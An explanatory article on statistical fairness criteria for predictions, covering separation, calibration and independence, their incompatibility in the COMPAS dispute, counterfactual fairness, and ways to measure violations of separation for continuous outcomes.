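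Suppose that 40 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women are programmers, and that 80 per cent of programmers and 10 per cent of other users visit the site, whatever their gender. If the advertiser predicts "programmer" for every visitor, the true positive rate is 80 per cent and the false positive rate 10 per cent for both men and women.

However, the advertiser probably doesn't know who is a programmer. Baer and colleagues consider a click on the advertisement a more realistic recorded response. Occupation is then an unobserved variable that affects both the click and the visits. Fixing the click does not close the path gender → programmer → visits, because the click is not on it.

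Suppose half of programmers and 10 per cent of other users click. Among men who click, 77 per cent are programmers, against 36 per cent of women who click. The same prediction then has the following rates:

| Recorded response | Outcome | Men predicted positive | Women predicted positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Programmer | 80% | 80% |
| Occupation | Not a programmer | 10% | 10% |
| Click | Clicked | 64% | 35% |
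| Click | Did not click | 29% | 14% |

The users and the prediction are the same, and only the variable that the auditor conditions on has changed. Test theory has the same structure, with ability in place of occupation and college grades in place of the click. A test with measurement invariance satisfies separation conditional on ability, but generally not conditional on grades.

### How often are features effects of the outcome?

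Baer and colleagues regard the first job advertisement graph as unrealistic and doubt that many situations resemble it. They argue that predictions are often about the future, so the features have to come before the response. This is right for loans, reoffending and job performance, which account for much of the debate about fairness.

But many predictions concern something that has already happened. *Classification* mentions financial fraud, which often leaves irregular patterns in the digits of a company's accounts. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) studies the detection of pneumonia from chest X-rays, where the disease causes the abnormalities in the image. Researchers call such tasks *anti-causal* because they involve predicting a cause from its effects.

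In these settings separation is possible but not guaranteed. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, compare six causal structures for a yes-or-no response, three in which the features cause the response and three in which the response causes the features. The graph guarantees separation in only one, which they call *label shift*. In that structure, the response causes the features, the groups differ only in how common each outcome is, and the model does not use A.

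Under label shift, the features are independent of A given Y, so every function of them satisfies separation. Separation is no longer guaranteed under what Pfohl and colleagues call *presentation shift*, where the same condition looks different in different groups. Makar and D'Amour give the example of heart disease, which produces very different electrocardiograms in children and adults.

The guarantee also disappears if the model uses A, which can make it more accurate. Consider a medical test that detects 80 per cent of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people. The disease affects 50 per cent of group 1 and 10 per cent of group 2, and the groups are of equal size. A doctor who follows the test satisfies equalized odds and is wrong 13 per cent of the time overall. But a member of group 2 who tests positive has only a 47 per cent chance of having the disease.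 A doctor who knows the group and wants to make as few mistakes as possible will therefore tell everyone in group 2 that they are healthy. This lowers the overall error rate to 12.5 per cent, but it also lowers the true positive rate in group 2 from 80 per cent to zero.

Leaving A out of the inputs doesn't guarantee separation if the features reveal A. An X-ray can show a patient's sex as well as their lungs, and a model can learn to use both. Many diagnoses also draw on causes of the disease, such as smoking. If smoking rates differ between groups, a prediction that uses smoking history has the same problem as one that uses the credit rating in the loan graph.

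If the recorded diagnosis is a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray, the image is a cause of the label, and the disease itself is unobserved, as the user's occupation was. Baer and colleagues' objection then applies in a milder form, since separation fails to the extent that the reading differs from the disease.

### Robustness when the population changes

The doctor who used group membership gained half a percentage point of accuracy. Suppose the disease rates are then reversed, so that 10 per cent of group 1 and half of group 2 are ill. A doctor who follows the test is still wrong 13 per cent of the time, but the doctor who keeps telling everyone in group 2 that they are healthy is now wrong 30.5 per cent of the time.

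Makar and D'Amour generalize this pattern. They consider populations that differ only in how A is distributed among people with each outcome. The overall frequency of the disease stays the same, and so does the way the disease and the attribute produce the features. A model is *risk invariant* if its average loss is the same in all these populations. For two groups, the average loss is

Σ P(Y = y) · [P(A = 0 | Y = y) · L₀(y) + P(A = 1 | Y = y) · L₁(y)], summed over y,

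where L₀(y) and L₁(y) are the average losses in the two groups at outcome y. Separation makes L₀(y) and L₁(y) equal, so the proportions of the groups no longer matter, and the model is risk invariant.

The converse is nearly true. The loss stays constant for all proportions only if L₀(y) = L₁(y) for every outcome y. When R is a yes-or-no decision and the loss counts mistakes, this condition is equalized odds. When R is a score, the condition is weaker than separation, because two groups can have the same average loss but different distributions of scores.

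Makar and D'Amour also show that the best risk-invariant model satisfies separation under further assumptions. The disease and the attribute may be correlated, but neither may cause the other. The disease must affect the image only through features X* that the attribute does not affect, and it must be possible to recover X* from the image. The best invariant prediction is then E(Y | X*), which satisfies separation because conditioning on Y blocks the only path between X* and A. They consider these assumptions plausible for pneumonia and sex, which interact little in a chest X-ray, but not for electrocardiograms and age.

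Separation still reduces accuracy in the original population, where the most accurate model generally uses the attribute and violates separation. Whether separation reduces accuracy therefore depends on the population in which accuracy is measured.

Makar and D'Amour tested this on 21,232 X-ray studies from the CheXpert collection. They selected the training data so that 90 per cent of pneumonia patients were women and 90 per cent of healthy patients were men, then varied this share from 10 to 95 per cent in the test data. An ordinary neural network did best when the test data resembled the training data, but deteriorated quickly as the association weakened or reversed. Models with smaller differences between men's and women's average scores at each outcome had steadier losses, but models with smaller violations of independence did not. The experiment measured only conditional-mean separation.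 Because the researchers created the association with sex themselves, the results are better evidence that the mechanism works than of how often it would occur in hospitals.

### Separation and counterfactual fairness

A prediction satisfies *counterfactual fairness* (Kusner and colleagues, 2017) if each person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to a different group. Because nobody can observe this directly, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues asked in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) what it implies for observable data. A counterfactually fair prediction uses only the part of the features that A does not affect, and the graph shows how that part is related to A.

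Counterfactual fairness implies separation when the response Y causes the features and A and Y are associated only through a common cause or through the way the data were selected. When the features cause Y and a hidden common cause links A and Y, counterfactual fairness implies independence instead.

Veitch and colleagues also find a case in which the features come before the response and separation nevertheless follows. Suppose group has no effect on repayment, but a bank keeps the files of all defaulters and loses some repayers' files, more often in group 2. In the surviving files, group and repayment are associated. The path is

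features → repayment → file kept ← group.

Looking only at surviving files opens this path at "file kept", and fixing repayment closes it again. This exception holds only if group does not affect repayment through any of the features. Otherwise, repayment would be a common effect, and fixing it would open a path, as it did for the interest rate.

In experiments on product reviews, the effect of penalizing violations of a criterion depended on whether the criterion matched the causal graph. One task was to predict from a review's text whether the product belonged to a clothing category, without relying on the reviewer's sentiment. Separation is the appropriate criterion here under the theory, because the category affects the text. Penalizing violations of separation made the model less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, whereas penalizing violations of independence made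 it more sensitive.

Anthis and Veitch (2023) prove in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that when A and Y are associated only because both affect who enters the data, a prediction is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies equalized odds. If this selection leaves the overall distribution of Y unchanged, the best counterfactually fair prediction in the selected data is also the most accurate one in the unselected population.

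Anthis and Veitch illustrated this with census data on income and a simulated protected attribute. In the selected data, a model that used the attribute was 87.7 per cent accurate and a counterfactually fair model was 86.1 per cent accurate. In the unselected data, the fair model was more accurate, at 86.6 per cent compared with 85.7 per cent, and did about as well as a model trained on that data. Its violation of equalized odds was only 0.002. However, Anthis and Veitch had built their assumptions into the data.

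Separation and counterfactual fairness are equivalent only if A has no effect on Y. In the job advertisement graph, gender affects occupation, so a prediction based on visits to Stack Exchange satisfies separation but is not counterfactually fair. Some women would have become programmers had they been men, and their predictions might then have been different.

It also requires faithfulness. Without it, separation can hold even when everyone's prediction depends on their group. Suppose a coin toss decides each person's hidden type. People of one type receive R = 1 in group 1 and R = 0 in group 2, and people of the other type receive the reverse. At every outcome, half of each group receives each prediction, so separation holds, yet changing anyone's group would change their prediction. Fawkes and Evans use a construction of this kind to prove that no set of conditional independences puts any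 lower limit on the share of people whose prediction would stay the same if their group changed.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, makes a similar point about independence. If ratings are Gaussian within each group, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes them independent of group. Whether the result is counterfactually fair depends on how a person's actual rating relates to the rating they would have had in the other group. This can't be learned from data, because nobody is observed in both groups.

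In the loan model, a prediction that satisfies separation can fail even under the simplest assumption about that relation. Suppose that moving any applicant from the lower group to the higher group would raise their rating by 2. The applicant's prediction, 2X − μ_A, would rise by 4 because of the rating and fall by 2 because of the group average, for a net increase of 2.

Fawkes and Evans also find that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually fair predictions are functions of features that A does not affect. If A affects every feature, as many researchers believe race does, only constant predictions are counterfactually fair.

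## Can a prediction satisfy separation and calibration together?

When groups differ in how often an outcome occurs, a prediction can satisfy either separation or calibration by group, but it can satisfy both only in special cases. The conflict became public in 2016 in a dispute over COMPAS, a 1-to-10 score that American courts used to assess the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the score's error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

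### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores from Broward County, Florida, with records of new arrests over the following two years. Scores of 5 or more count as high risk.

| Defendants | Reoffended | High risk, among those who did not reoffend | Low risk, among those who reoffended | Reoffended, among those at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
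| Black | 51% | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White | 39% | 23% | 48% | 59% |

The false positive and false negative rates, shown in the two middle columns, differ widely between the groups, so separation fails. Northpointe relied on the last column, where the groups are close. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both observations, finding that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and that its error rates differed between the groups at every cutoff for high risk.

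The figures in the last column are less reliable than the error rates. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 per cent. Correcting it changes the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. Let p be a group's *base rate*, the share of its members with Y = 1, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of its high-risk members who reoffend. The group's false positives are a share FPR · (1 − p) of its members, and its true positives are a share TPR · p. The ratio of the first share to the second is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

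FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For Black defendants, COMPAS had a PPV of 63 per cent and a true positive rate of 72 per cent. If both had been the same for white defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27 per cent, still far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants.

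Such a gap can affect sentencing. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives defendants rated high-risk a longer sentence. If the extra time were one year, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants.

### Equal error rates, unequal repayment

The loan table shows the reverse situation: equal error rates, but 60 of 64 approved applicants repay in group 1 and only 30 of 42 in group 2. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, explains the difference. For people in group a who receive prediction r,

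odds of Y = 1 given r = (odds of Y = 1 in group a) · P(R = r | Y = 1, A = a) / P(R = r | Y = 0, A = a).

Under separation, the last ratio is the same in every group. For approval it is 0.75/0.2 = 3.75. The odds of repayment are 80 to 20, or 4, in group 1, and 40 to 60, or 2/3, in group 2. Multiplying by 3.75 gives odds of 15 and 2.5 among those approved, so group 1's odds are still six times group 2's.

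Sufficiency requires the odds to be equal at every prediction. If the base rates differ, this can happen only when the ratio is zero or infinite for every r. Each prediction then occurs with only one outcome, so anyone who knows which outcome goes with each prediction can determine every outcome without error.

*Classification* proves a similar result for yes-or-no predictions, assuming only that the false positive rate is above zero. The one trivial exception is a prediction that is always wrong, which satisfies both criteria because reversing it gives the truth.

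### Equal averages are enough for a conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration by group conflicts with two "balance" conditions: people with Y = 1 must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with Y = 0. For a yes-or-no response, these two conditions are conditional-mean separation, so relaxing separation to averages doesn't remove the conflict.

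Take two groups with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5.

1. Under calibration by group, a share r of the people with score r have Y = 1. Averaging over all scores, each group's average score equals its base rate.
2. Let m₁ be the average score of people with Y = 1 and m₀ that of people with Y = 0. By the balance conditions, both numbers are the same in the two groups.
3. A group's average score is a weighted average of m₁ and m₀, which gives 0.3 = 0.3 · m₁ + 0.7 · m₀ and 0.5 = 0.5 · m₁ + 0.5 · m₀.
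4. The equation for the second group gives m₁ = 1 − m₀. Substituting this into the equation for the first gives 0.4 · m₀ = 0, so m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1.
5. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with Y = 1 must score exactly 1 and everyone with Y = 0 exactly 0.

The same argument works for any two different base rates, so the conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. If the base rates are equal, the bank can satisfy all the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score doesn't help it tell applicants apart.

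The proof uses calibration only in step 1, so requiring each group's average score to equal its base rate would be enough. But sufficiency can't replace calibration, because it allows arbitrary labels. Suppose applicants have repayment probabilities of 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent. In group 1, these levels make up 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of applicants, and in group 2 the shares are reversed. If the bank labels the levels 1, 3, 0 and 2, the score satisfies sufficiency, and repayers and defaulters in both groups all have an average score of 1.5. Conditional-mean separation holds because the labels are scrambled, but full separation still fails.

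### How close can a score come?

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem. If a score nearly satisfies all three conditions, then either it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

An identity from Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, makes it possible to calculate how large the violation must be. Let d₁ be the difference between the average scores of groups a and b among people with Y = 1, and d₀ the difference among people with Y = 0. For a score that is calibrated by group, the identity becomes

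p_a · d₁ + (1 − p_a) · d₀ = (p_a − p_b) · (1 − q),

where q is the share of the variance in Y that the score explains in group b.

Suppose the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3 and the score explains a quarter of the variance. The right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, so the groups' average scores must differ by at least 0.15 for at least one of the two outcomes. To keep both differences within 0.05, the score would have to explain at least three quarters of the variance. When an outcome is hard to predict, as reoffending is, it is hard to come close to satisfying both separation and calibration unless the base rates are similar.

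### The general theorem and its exceptions

*Classification* also proves a theorem that is not limited to yes-or-no outcomes. If every combination of values of A, R and Y has positive probability, separation and sufficiency together make A independent of the pair (R, Y). For variables with separate values, a short proof is:

1. By separation, P(A = a | R = r, Y = y) = P(A = a | Y = y).
2. By sufficiency, P(A = a | R = r, Y = y) = P(A = a | R = r).
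3. Hence P(A = a | Y = y) = P(A = a | R = r) for every pair of values r and y.
4. Hold r fixed and let y vary. The right-hand side doesn't change, so P(A = a | Y = y) is the same for every y and must equal P(A = a).
5. By step 1, P(A = a | R = r, Y = y) also equals P(A = a), so A is independent of (R, Y).

If the distribution of outcomes differs between groups, A and Y are dependent, and no prediction can satisfy both criteria under this assumption. If the distribution is the same in every group, both criteria can hold, but only if the predictions also have the same distribution in every group.

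Step 4 assumes that every outcome occurs with the same prediction r. Perfect prediction violates this assumption, because each prediction occurs with only one outcome. The theorem can also fail to apply to an imperfect prediction. Suppose each borrower repays 0, 5,000 or 10,000 dollars. Twenty per cent of group 1 and 60 per cent of group 2 repay nothing, and the rest of each group is split equally between the two larger sums. The bank can identify those who will repay nothing, and forecasts 0 for them, but it can't tell the others apart and forecasts 7,500 for all of them.

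Separation holds because everyone with the same outcome receives the same forecast. Sufficiency and calibration by group hold because, in both groups, outcomes of 5,000 and 10,000 are equally likely when the forecast is 7,500. The bank has perfectly predicted the part of the outcome that differs between the groups, and the remaining uncertainty is the same for both. Grazioso and colleagues extend the incompatibility proofs to outcomes with many classes, where such exceptions become possible.

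The theorem also assumes that both criteria apply to the same prediction. A bank can have a calibrated score and still make decisions that satisfy equalized odds. In the loan table, the bank could score each applicant by the repayment rate of their cell, which is 0.94 for approved and 0.56 for refused applicants in group 1, and 0.71 and 0.17 in group 2. This score is calibrated by group, and a common cut-off of 0.6 reproduces the bank's decisions, which have equal error rates across the groups. The score itself violates separation, and a cut-off of 0.8 would exclude all of group 2.

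The decisions in this example do not satisfy sufficiency, even though the score does, because approved applicants repay at different rates across groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) instead starts from group-calibrated scores, requires the final decisions to satisfy sufficiency, and looks for those that deviate least from separation. The resulting classifiers often perform almost as well as the best ones required only to satisfy sufficiency.

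### Continuous outcomes

The argument from averages carries over to a continuous response if the average prediction is a linear function of the outcome. Suppose that conditional-mean separation holds with

E(R | Y = y, A = a) = c + b · y

in every group, and let μ_a be group a's average outcome. Calibration by group makes the group's average prediction equal to μ_a, so μ_a = c + b · μ_a. If two groups have different average outcomes, this is possible only with b = 1 and c = 0.

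The average of R given Y is then Y, and calibration means that the average of Y given R is R. If the variances are finite, then E(RY) = E(Y²) and E(RY) = E(R²). Therefore E[(R − Y)²] = 0, so the prediction is perfect. A yes-or-no response always satisfies the linearity condition.

The conclusion can fail without linearity. In the example with three repayment levels, the average forecast is 0 for borrowers who repay nothing and 7,500 for those who repay either of the larger sums, so it is not a linear function of repayment. These forecasts satisfy both calibration by group and separation, even though they are imperfect and the groups' average repayments differ.

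Separation and calibration conflict in the Gaussian loan model, where the lower group's ratings average 0 and the higher group's average 2. The best prediction, R = X, satisfies sufficiency and calibration by group, but the groups' average predictions differ by 1 at any given outcome. The most accurate linear prediction under separation, 0.4 + 1.2X − 0.6μ_A, removes that difference. But a prediction of 1 then corresponds to a rating of 0.5 in the lower group and 1.5 in the higher group. An applicant's rating equals the expected profit on the loan, so the groups' average outcomes differ by 1 at any given prediction.

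A bank could choose a prediction in between, such as X − k · μ_A with k between 0 and ½. The groups' average predictions then differ by 1 − 2k at a given outcome, and their average outcomes differ by 2k at a given prediction, so the two differences always add up to 1.

### Separation and independence

A useful prediction of a yes-or-no response cannot satisfy both separation and independence unless the base rates are equal. Under separation, the difference between two groups in the probability of prediction r is

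P(R = r | A = a) − P(R = r | A = b) = (p_a − p_b) · [P(R = r | Y = 1) − P(R = r | Y = 0)].

Independence requires this to be zero for every r, so either the base rates are equal, or the prediction has the same distribution for both outcomes and carries no information about the outcome.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time. The bank can satisfy both statistical parity (independence) and equalized odds by preselecting, in each group, 30 per cent of those who would repay on time and 30 per cent of those who would not, but a lottery would do the same. If it preselects 70 per cent of the good borrowers in each group and 30 per cent of each group as a whole, its false positive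 rate is 10 per cent for experienced workers and 26 per cent for young ones. They therefore recommend examining base rates before relying on independence, which some Dutch assessments of discrimination use.

With three or more outcomes, a useful prediction can satisfy both separation and independence, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. Suppose 20 per cent of group 1 default, 60 per cent repay late and 20 per cent repay on time, while in group 2 the shares are 40, 20 and 40 per cent. A bank that approves 10 per cent of defaulters, 50 per cent of late payers and 90 per cent of on-time payers in each group satisfies separation, and it also approves half of each group. The overall approval rates match only because of these particular numbers, and a small change in the groups' shares or the approval rates for each outcome would make them differ. For numerical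 outcomes, no such match is possible if the average prediction is a linear function of the outcome with a nonzero slope and the groups' average outcomes differ, because their average predictions must then differ too.

Independence and sufficiency have no such exception. Together they always make A independent of Y, however many values the outcome has.

Developers sometimes try to remove group information from the features before training a model. Matsui Smola and Smola show that, for a yes-or-no response with unequal base rates, features that are independent of A both overall and at each outcome carry no information about Y. Features that hide the group only partly can still be useful. Matsui Smola and Smola derive the best possible trade-off between fairness and predictive information, in which a larger difference in base rates means giving up more fairness for the same information.

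## How is a violation measured when outcomes are continuous?

An auditor can measure a violation of separation by comparing error rates across groups when the outcome is yes or no. But if the outcome is the exact amount each borrower repaid, too few borrowers share an outcome to make that comparison, so the auditor has to pool borrowers with similar outcomes. Methods differ in how they do this.

### Sorting outcomes into bands

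The simplest method is to sort repayments into bands and treat everyone in a band as having the same outcome. As shown earlier, this can produce false alarms when the groups' repayments cluster in different parts of a band. It can also hide a violation. Suppose that in the band from 5,000 to 6,000 dollars, group 1's repayments cluster near 5,900 and group 2's near 5,100. If the bank forecasts group 1 perfectly but overestimates every repayment in group 2 by 800 dollars, both groups' forecasts cluster near 5,900, and the auditor sees no difference.

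Bands of 100 dollars would limit the first error to 100 dollars, but each would hold about a tenth as many borrowers, and small samples create a different error. If the auditor also sorts the predictions into bands, the conditional mutual information between R and A given Y can be computed from counts. Xu gives the main term of this estimate's upward bias:

(outcome bands) × (prediction bands − 1) × (groups − 1) / (2n),

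where n is the number of people. With ten bands for each variable, two groups and 1,000 borrowers, the bias is about 0.045, even if separation holds exactly within every band. *FairReweighing* adds that someone has to decide where the lines between bands fall, which introduces settings that need manual tuning.

Within each band, the auditor also needs a way to compare the two groups' predictions. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) uses the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average amount by which one group's predictions must move to match the other's. The paper holds a legitimate feature fixed, such as income, but the method works equally well with the outcome. If group 1's forecasts are y ± 1 and group 2's are y ± 3, in thousands of dollars, with both signs equally likely, the distance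 is 2,000 dollars, although the averages are the same.

The auditor must then combine the distances from all the bands into one number. Ghassemi and colleagues consider weighting each band equally or by its share of people. Suppose the distance is 2,000 dollars in one of ten bands, which holds 1 per cent of borrowers, and zero in the rest. The overall distance is 200 dollars with equal weights and 20 dollars with population weights.

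### Guessing the group with two classifiers

Steinberg and colleagues avoid bands by guessing the group instead of estimating how predictions are distributed in each group. They train one classifier to guess the group A from the outcome Y, and another to guess it from Y and the prediction R together. Under separation, R adds no information about A once Y is known, so the second classifier should guess no better than the first. Each classifier fits a smooth function to all the data, so it pools people with similar outcomes.

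Let q(a | y) be the probability that the classifier without R assigns to group a, and q(a | y, r) the probability from the classifier with R. Steinberg and colleagues use these to estimate two quantities. The *density ratio* compares how common a prediction is in the two groups at a given outcome. By Bayes' rule,

Separation requires that, among people with the same outcome y, the prediction r has the same distribution in both groups. When outcomes are continuous, a violation can be measured by how far the ratio of the two groups' densities of r, given y, departs from 1. By Bayes' rule, this ratio can be written in terms of the odds of belonging to group 1 rather than group 2:

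P(r | A = 1, y) / P(r | A = 2, y) = [odds of group 1 given y and r] / [odds of group 1 given y].

The estimate replaces the true odds with the classifiers' odds and averages the ratio over everyone in the data. Under separation, the ratio is 1 for everyone.

Their other estimator is for the conditional mutual information:

I(R; A | Y) ≈ (1/n) · Σ log [ q(aᵢ | yᵢ, rᵢ) / q(aᵢ | yᵢ) ], summed over the n people.

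Here aᵢ is person i's actual group. To put the result on a scale from 0 to 1, they divide it by the uncertainty about A that remains once Y is known. They estimate this uncertainty as the average of −log q(aᵢ | yᵢ).

For example, suppose five borrowers from each group repaid about 7,000 dollars each. The bank had given high forecasts to four of the five in group 1 and one of the five in group 2, and low forecasts to the rest.

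| Forecast | Group 1 | Group 2 | q(group 1), without R | q(group 1), with R | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The average density ratio is (5 × 4 + 5 × 0.25)/10 = 2.125. For the mutual information, the classifier with R assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct group for eight borrowers and 0.2 for the other two. With natural logarithms, the estimate is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. The uncertainty about a borrower's group after the repayment is known is log 2 = 0.69. The scaled value is therefore 0.19/0.69 = 0.28, which means the forecast removes 28 per cent of that uncertainty.

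Steinberg and colleagues tried both measures on the simulated data described earlier.

| Simulated predictions | Average density ratio | Scaled mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise in both groups | 1.02 | −0.01 |
| Noise with a different variance in each group | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| Outcomes shifted in one group | 6.36 | 0.84 |
| Predictions shifted in one group | 9.71 | 0.89 |

Both measures rank the four cases in the same order, but they behaved differently on data about crime in 1,994 American communities. Steinberg and colleagues trained a series of models on this data with increasing pressure towards equal average predictions, and the density ratio reached its ideal value sooner than the mutual information did. The researchers explain that the ratio is an average, so unfairness to one group can offset unfairness to the other.

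But such offsetting is impossible with exact probabilities. If every prediction that occurs in group 1 also occurs in group 2, the ratio averages exactly 1 over group 2 and at least 1 over group 1 (1 and 3.25 in the example above). The overall average therefore equals 1 only under separation, and errors in the classifiers are a likelier explanation than offsetting.

The density ratio is also unstable. If a classifier gives one borrower in a thousand a 0.999 probability of belonging to group 1, when the probability based on the outcome alone is 0.5, that borrower's ratio is 999. This adds about 1 to the average by itself. Steinberg and colleagues found the mutual information more robust and easier to interpret.

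Both measures depend on the quality of the classifiers. On data that neither classifier has seen, the expected value of the mutual information estimate is

I(R; A | Y) + (error of the classifier without R) − (error of the classifier with R),

where each error is the average amount by which the classifier's log probabilities fall short of the best possible ones. A weak classifier without R therefore exaggerates the violation, and a weak classifier with R hides it. This also explains how the estimate can fall slightly below zero, as in the first row of the table.

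Suppose again that the forecasts are y ± 1 in group 1 and y ± 3 in group 2. A logistic regression on R and Y learns nothing from the forecast, because its log odds are linear in R and neither group tends to get higher forecasts for the same outcome. The estimated violation is therefore zero. Adding the squared error (R − Y)² as an input lets the classifier identify everyone's group. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a fair prediction from a badly chosen classifier, and recommend plotting the data to check.

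General-purpose estimators of mutual information also exist. In *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020) consider them too slow to use as a training penalty and replace the logistic classifier with one that has an exact solution.

### What a small value guarantees

According to Hertweck and Räz, in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, it is an open question what philosophical meaning the scaled values between 0 and 1 have. But the unscaled value does limit how much any auditor can find. Let h(R) be any bounded quantity that an auditor computes from the prediction, such as approval at some cut-off, and let g(A) be any bounded function of the attribute. Xu proves that, on average over outcomes,

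|cov(h(R), g(A) | Y)| ≤ max|h| · max|g| · √(2 · I(R; A | Y)).

Xu states this for functions with an average of zero at every outcome, but it holds for all bounded functions:

1. At a fixed outcome y, the covariance is the sum of h(r) · g(a) · [p(r, a | y) − p(r | y) · p(a | y)] over all r and a.
2. It is therefore at most max|h| · max|g| times the sum of the absolute differences in the square brackets.
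3. Pinsker's inequality limits that sum to √(2 · I_y), where I_y is the mutual information between R and A at outcome y.
4. The average of the square roots over all outcomes is at most the square root of the average, which gives the bound.

To express the bound in terms of approval rates, let h be ½ for approved and −½ for refused applicants, and let g be ½ for group 1 and −½ for group 2. If the groups are equally common at every outcome, the covariance of h and g is a quarter of the difference between the groups' approval rates, so the average size of that difference is at most √(2 · I). For the ten borrowers, the bound is √(2 × 0.193) = 0.62. The actual difference at a cut-off between the high and low forecasts is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the bound is nearly exact.

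Because of the square root, a conditional mutual information of only 0.01 still allows an average difference of 14 percentage points. Approval rates of 57 and 43 per cent, for example, give a value of almost exactly 0.01. To guarantee an average difference below 5 points, the value has to be about 0.001. If one group makes up only 10 per cent of people at each outcome, the limits on the difference are almost three times as large. The guarantee covers the average over outcomes, so the difference at a rare outcome can be much larger. It also applies only to the true conditional mutual information, not to an estimate.

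Mutual information ignores the size of the differences between predictions. In the earlier example with two groups of 101 borrowers, most forecasts differed between the groups by only 20 dollars. No forecast occurs in both groups, so the forecast determines the group and the scaled mutual information is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is only 39 dollars. An auditor who wants protection against every possible cut-off should use mutual information. If the bank uses its forecasts to set prices, the distance in dollars describes the harm better.

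### Continuous attributes

Steinberg and colleagues' classifiers choose among a limited number of groups, so they can't handle an attribute such as exact age. *Maximal correlation*, also named after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, has no such limit. It is the largest correlation that anyone can produce by transforming the two variables:

max over f and g of corr( f(R), g(A) | Y = y ).

This is zero only if R and A are independent at outcome y, so separation holds exactly when it is zero at almost every outcome. For example, choosing g(A) as the squared distance from the average age reveals forecasts that are too low for both the youngest and the oldest borrowers, which a covariance with age can miss. For the ten borrowers above, the maximal correlation is 0.6.

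When maximal correlation is estimated from a sample, the functions it maximizes over must be restricted. Otherwise, if every borrower has a different forecast, some function f maps each forecast to that borrower's group, and the sample correlation is 1 even for a fair prediction. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui based a training penalty on maximal correlation in 2019. In *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (2020), Romano, Bates and Candès compare their method with this penalty and note that the penalty accepts continuous outcomes and attributes but only one-dimensional predictions.

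*FairReweighing*, by Xi and Yu, instead extends the mutual information estimator. It replaces the two classifiers with two linear regressions that predict A, and assumes that A follows a bell curve around each regression's prediction. The formula is otherwise unchanged:

C = (1/n) · Σ log [ q(aᵢ | yᵢ, rᵢ) / q(aᵢ | yᵢ) ].

This expression simplifies a great deal. Let s₁ be the typical error (the root mean squared residual) of the regression on Y and R, and s₂ that of the regression on Y alone. Because the bell curves use these same errors as their widths, the squared terms cancel, leaving

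C = log(s₂ / s₁) = −½ · log(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the partial correlation of R and A given Y. The measure is therefore zero exactly when equalized correlations holds, and has the same weaknesses. It is zero for the forecasts y ± 1 and y ± 3, which violate separation. It is 0.06 for the forecasts capped at 5,000 dollars, which satisfy separation but have a partial correlation of one third.

The paper's detailed formulas also contain a slip. The definition requires the second regression to predict A from the response Y, but the printed version predicts it from the prediction R. Taken literally, it measures the partial correlation of Y and A given R, which is Cleary's rule in Darlington's table and a form of sufficiency. The Gaussian loan model shows how much this matters:

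| Prediction | Separation | C, using the response | C, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Violated | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.4 + 1.2X − 0.6μ_A | Satisfied | 0 | 0.09 |

The printed formula ranks the two predictions in the wrong order. Xi and Yu's results suggest that their software uses the correct version. In their experiments on crime rates and law school grades, C fell whenever Steinberg and colleagues' measures of separation fell, whereas sufficiency often gets worse as separation improves. On the crime data, with the percentage of residents of a given race as a continuous attribute, their method reduced C from 0.205 to about 0.01. By the formula above, this means the partial correlation fell from about 0.58 to 0.15.

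### Why no test works for every distribution

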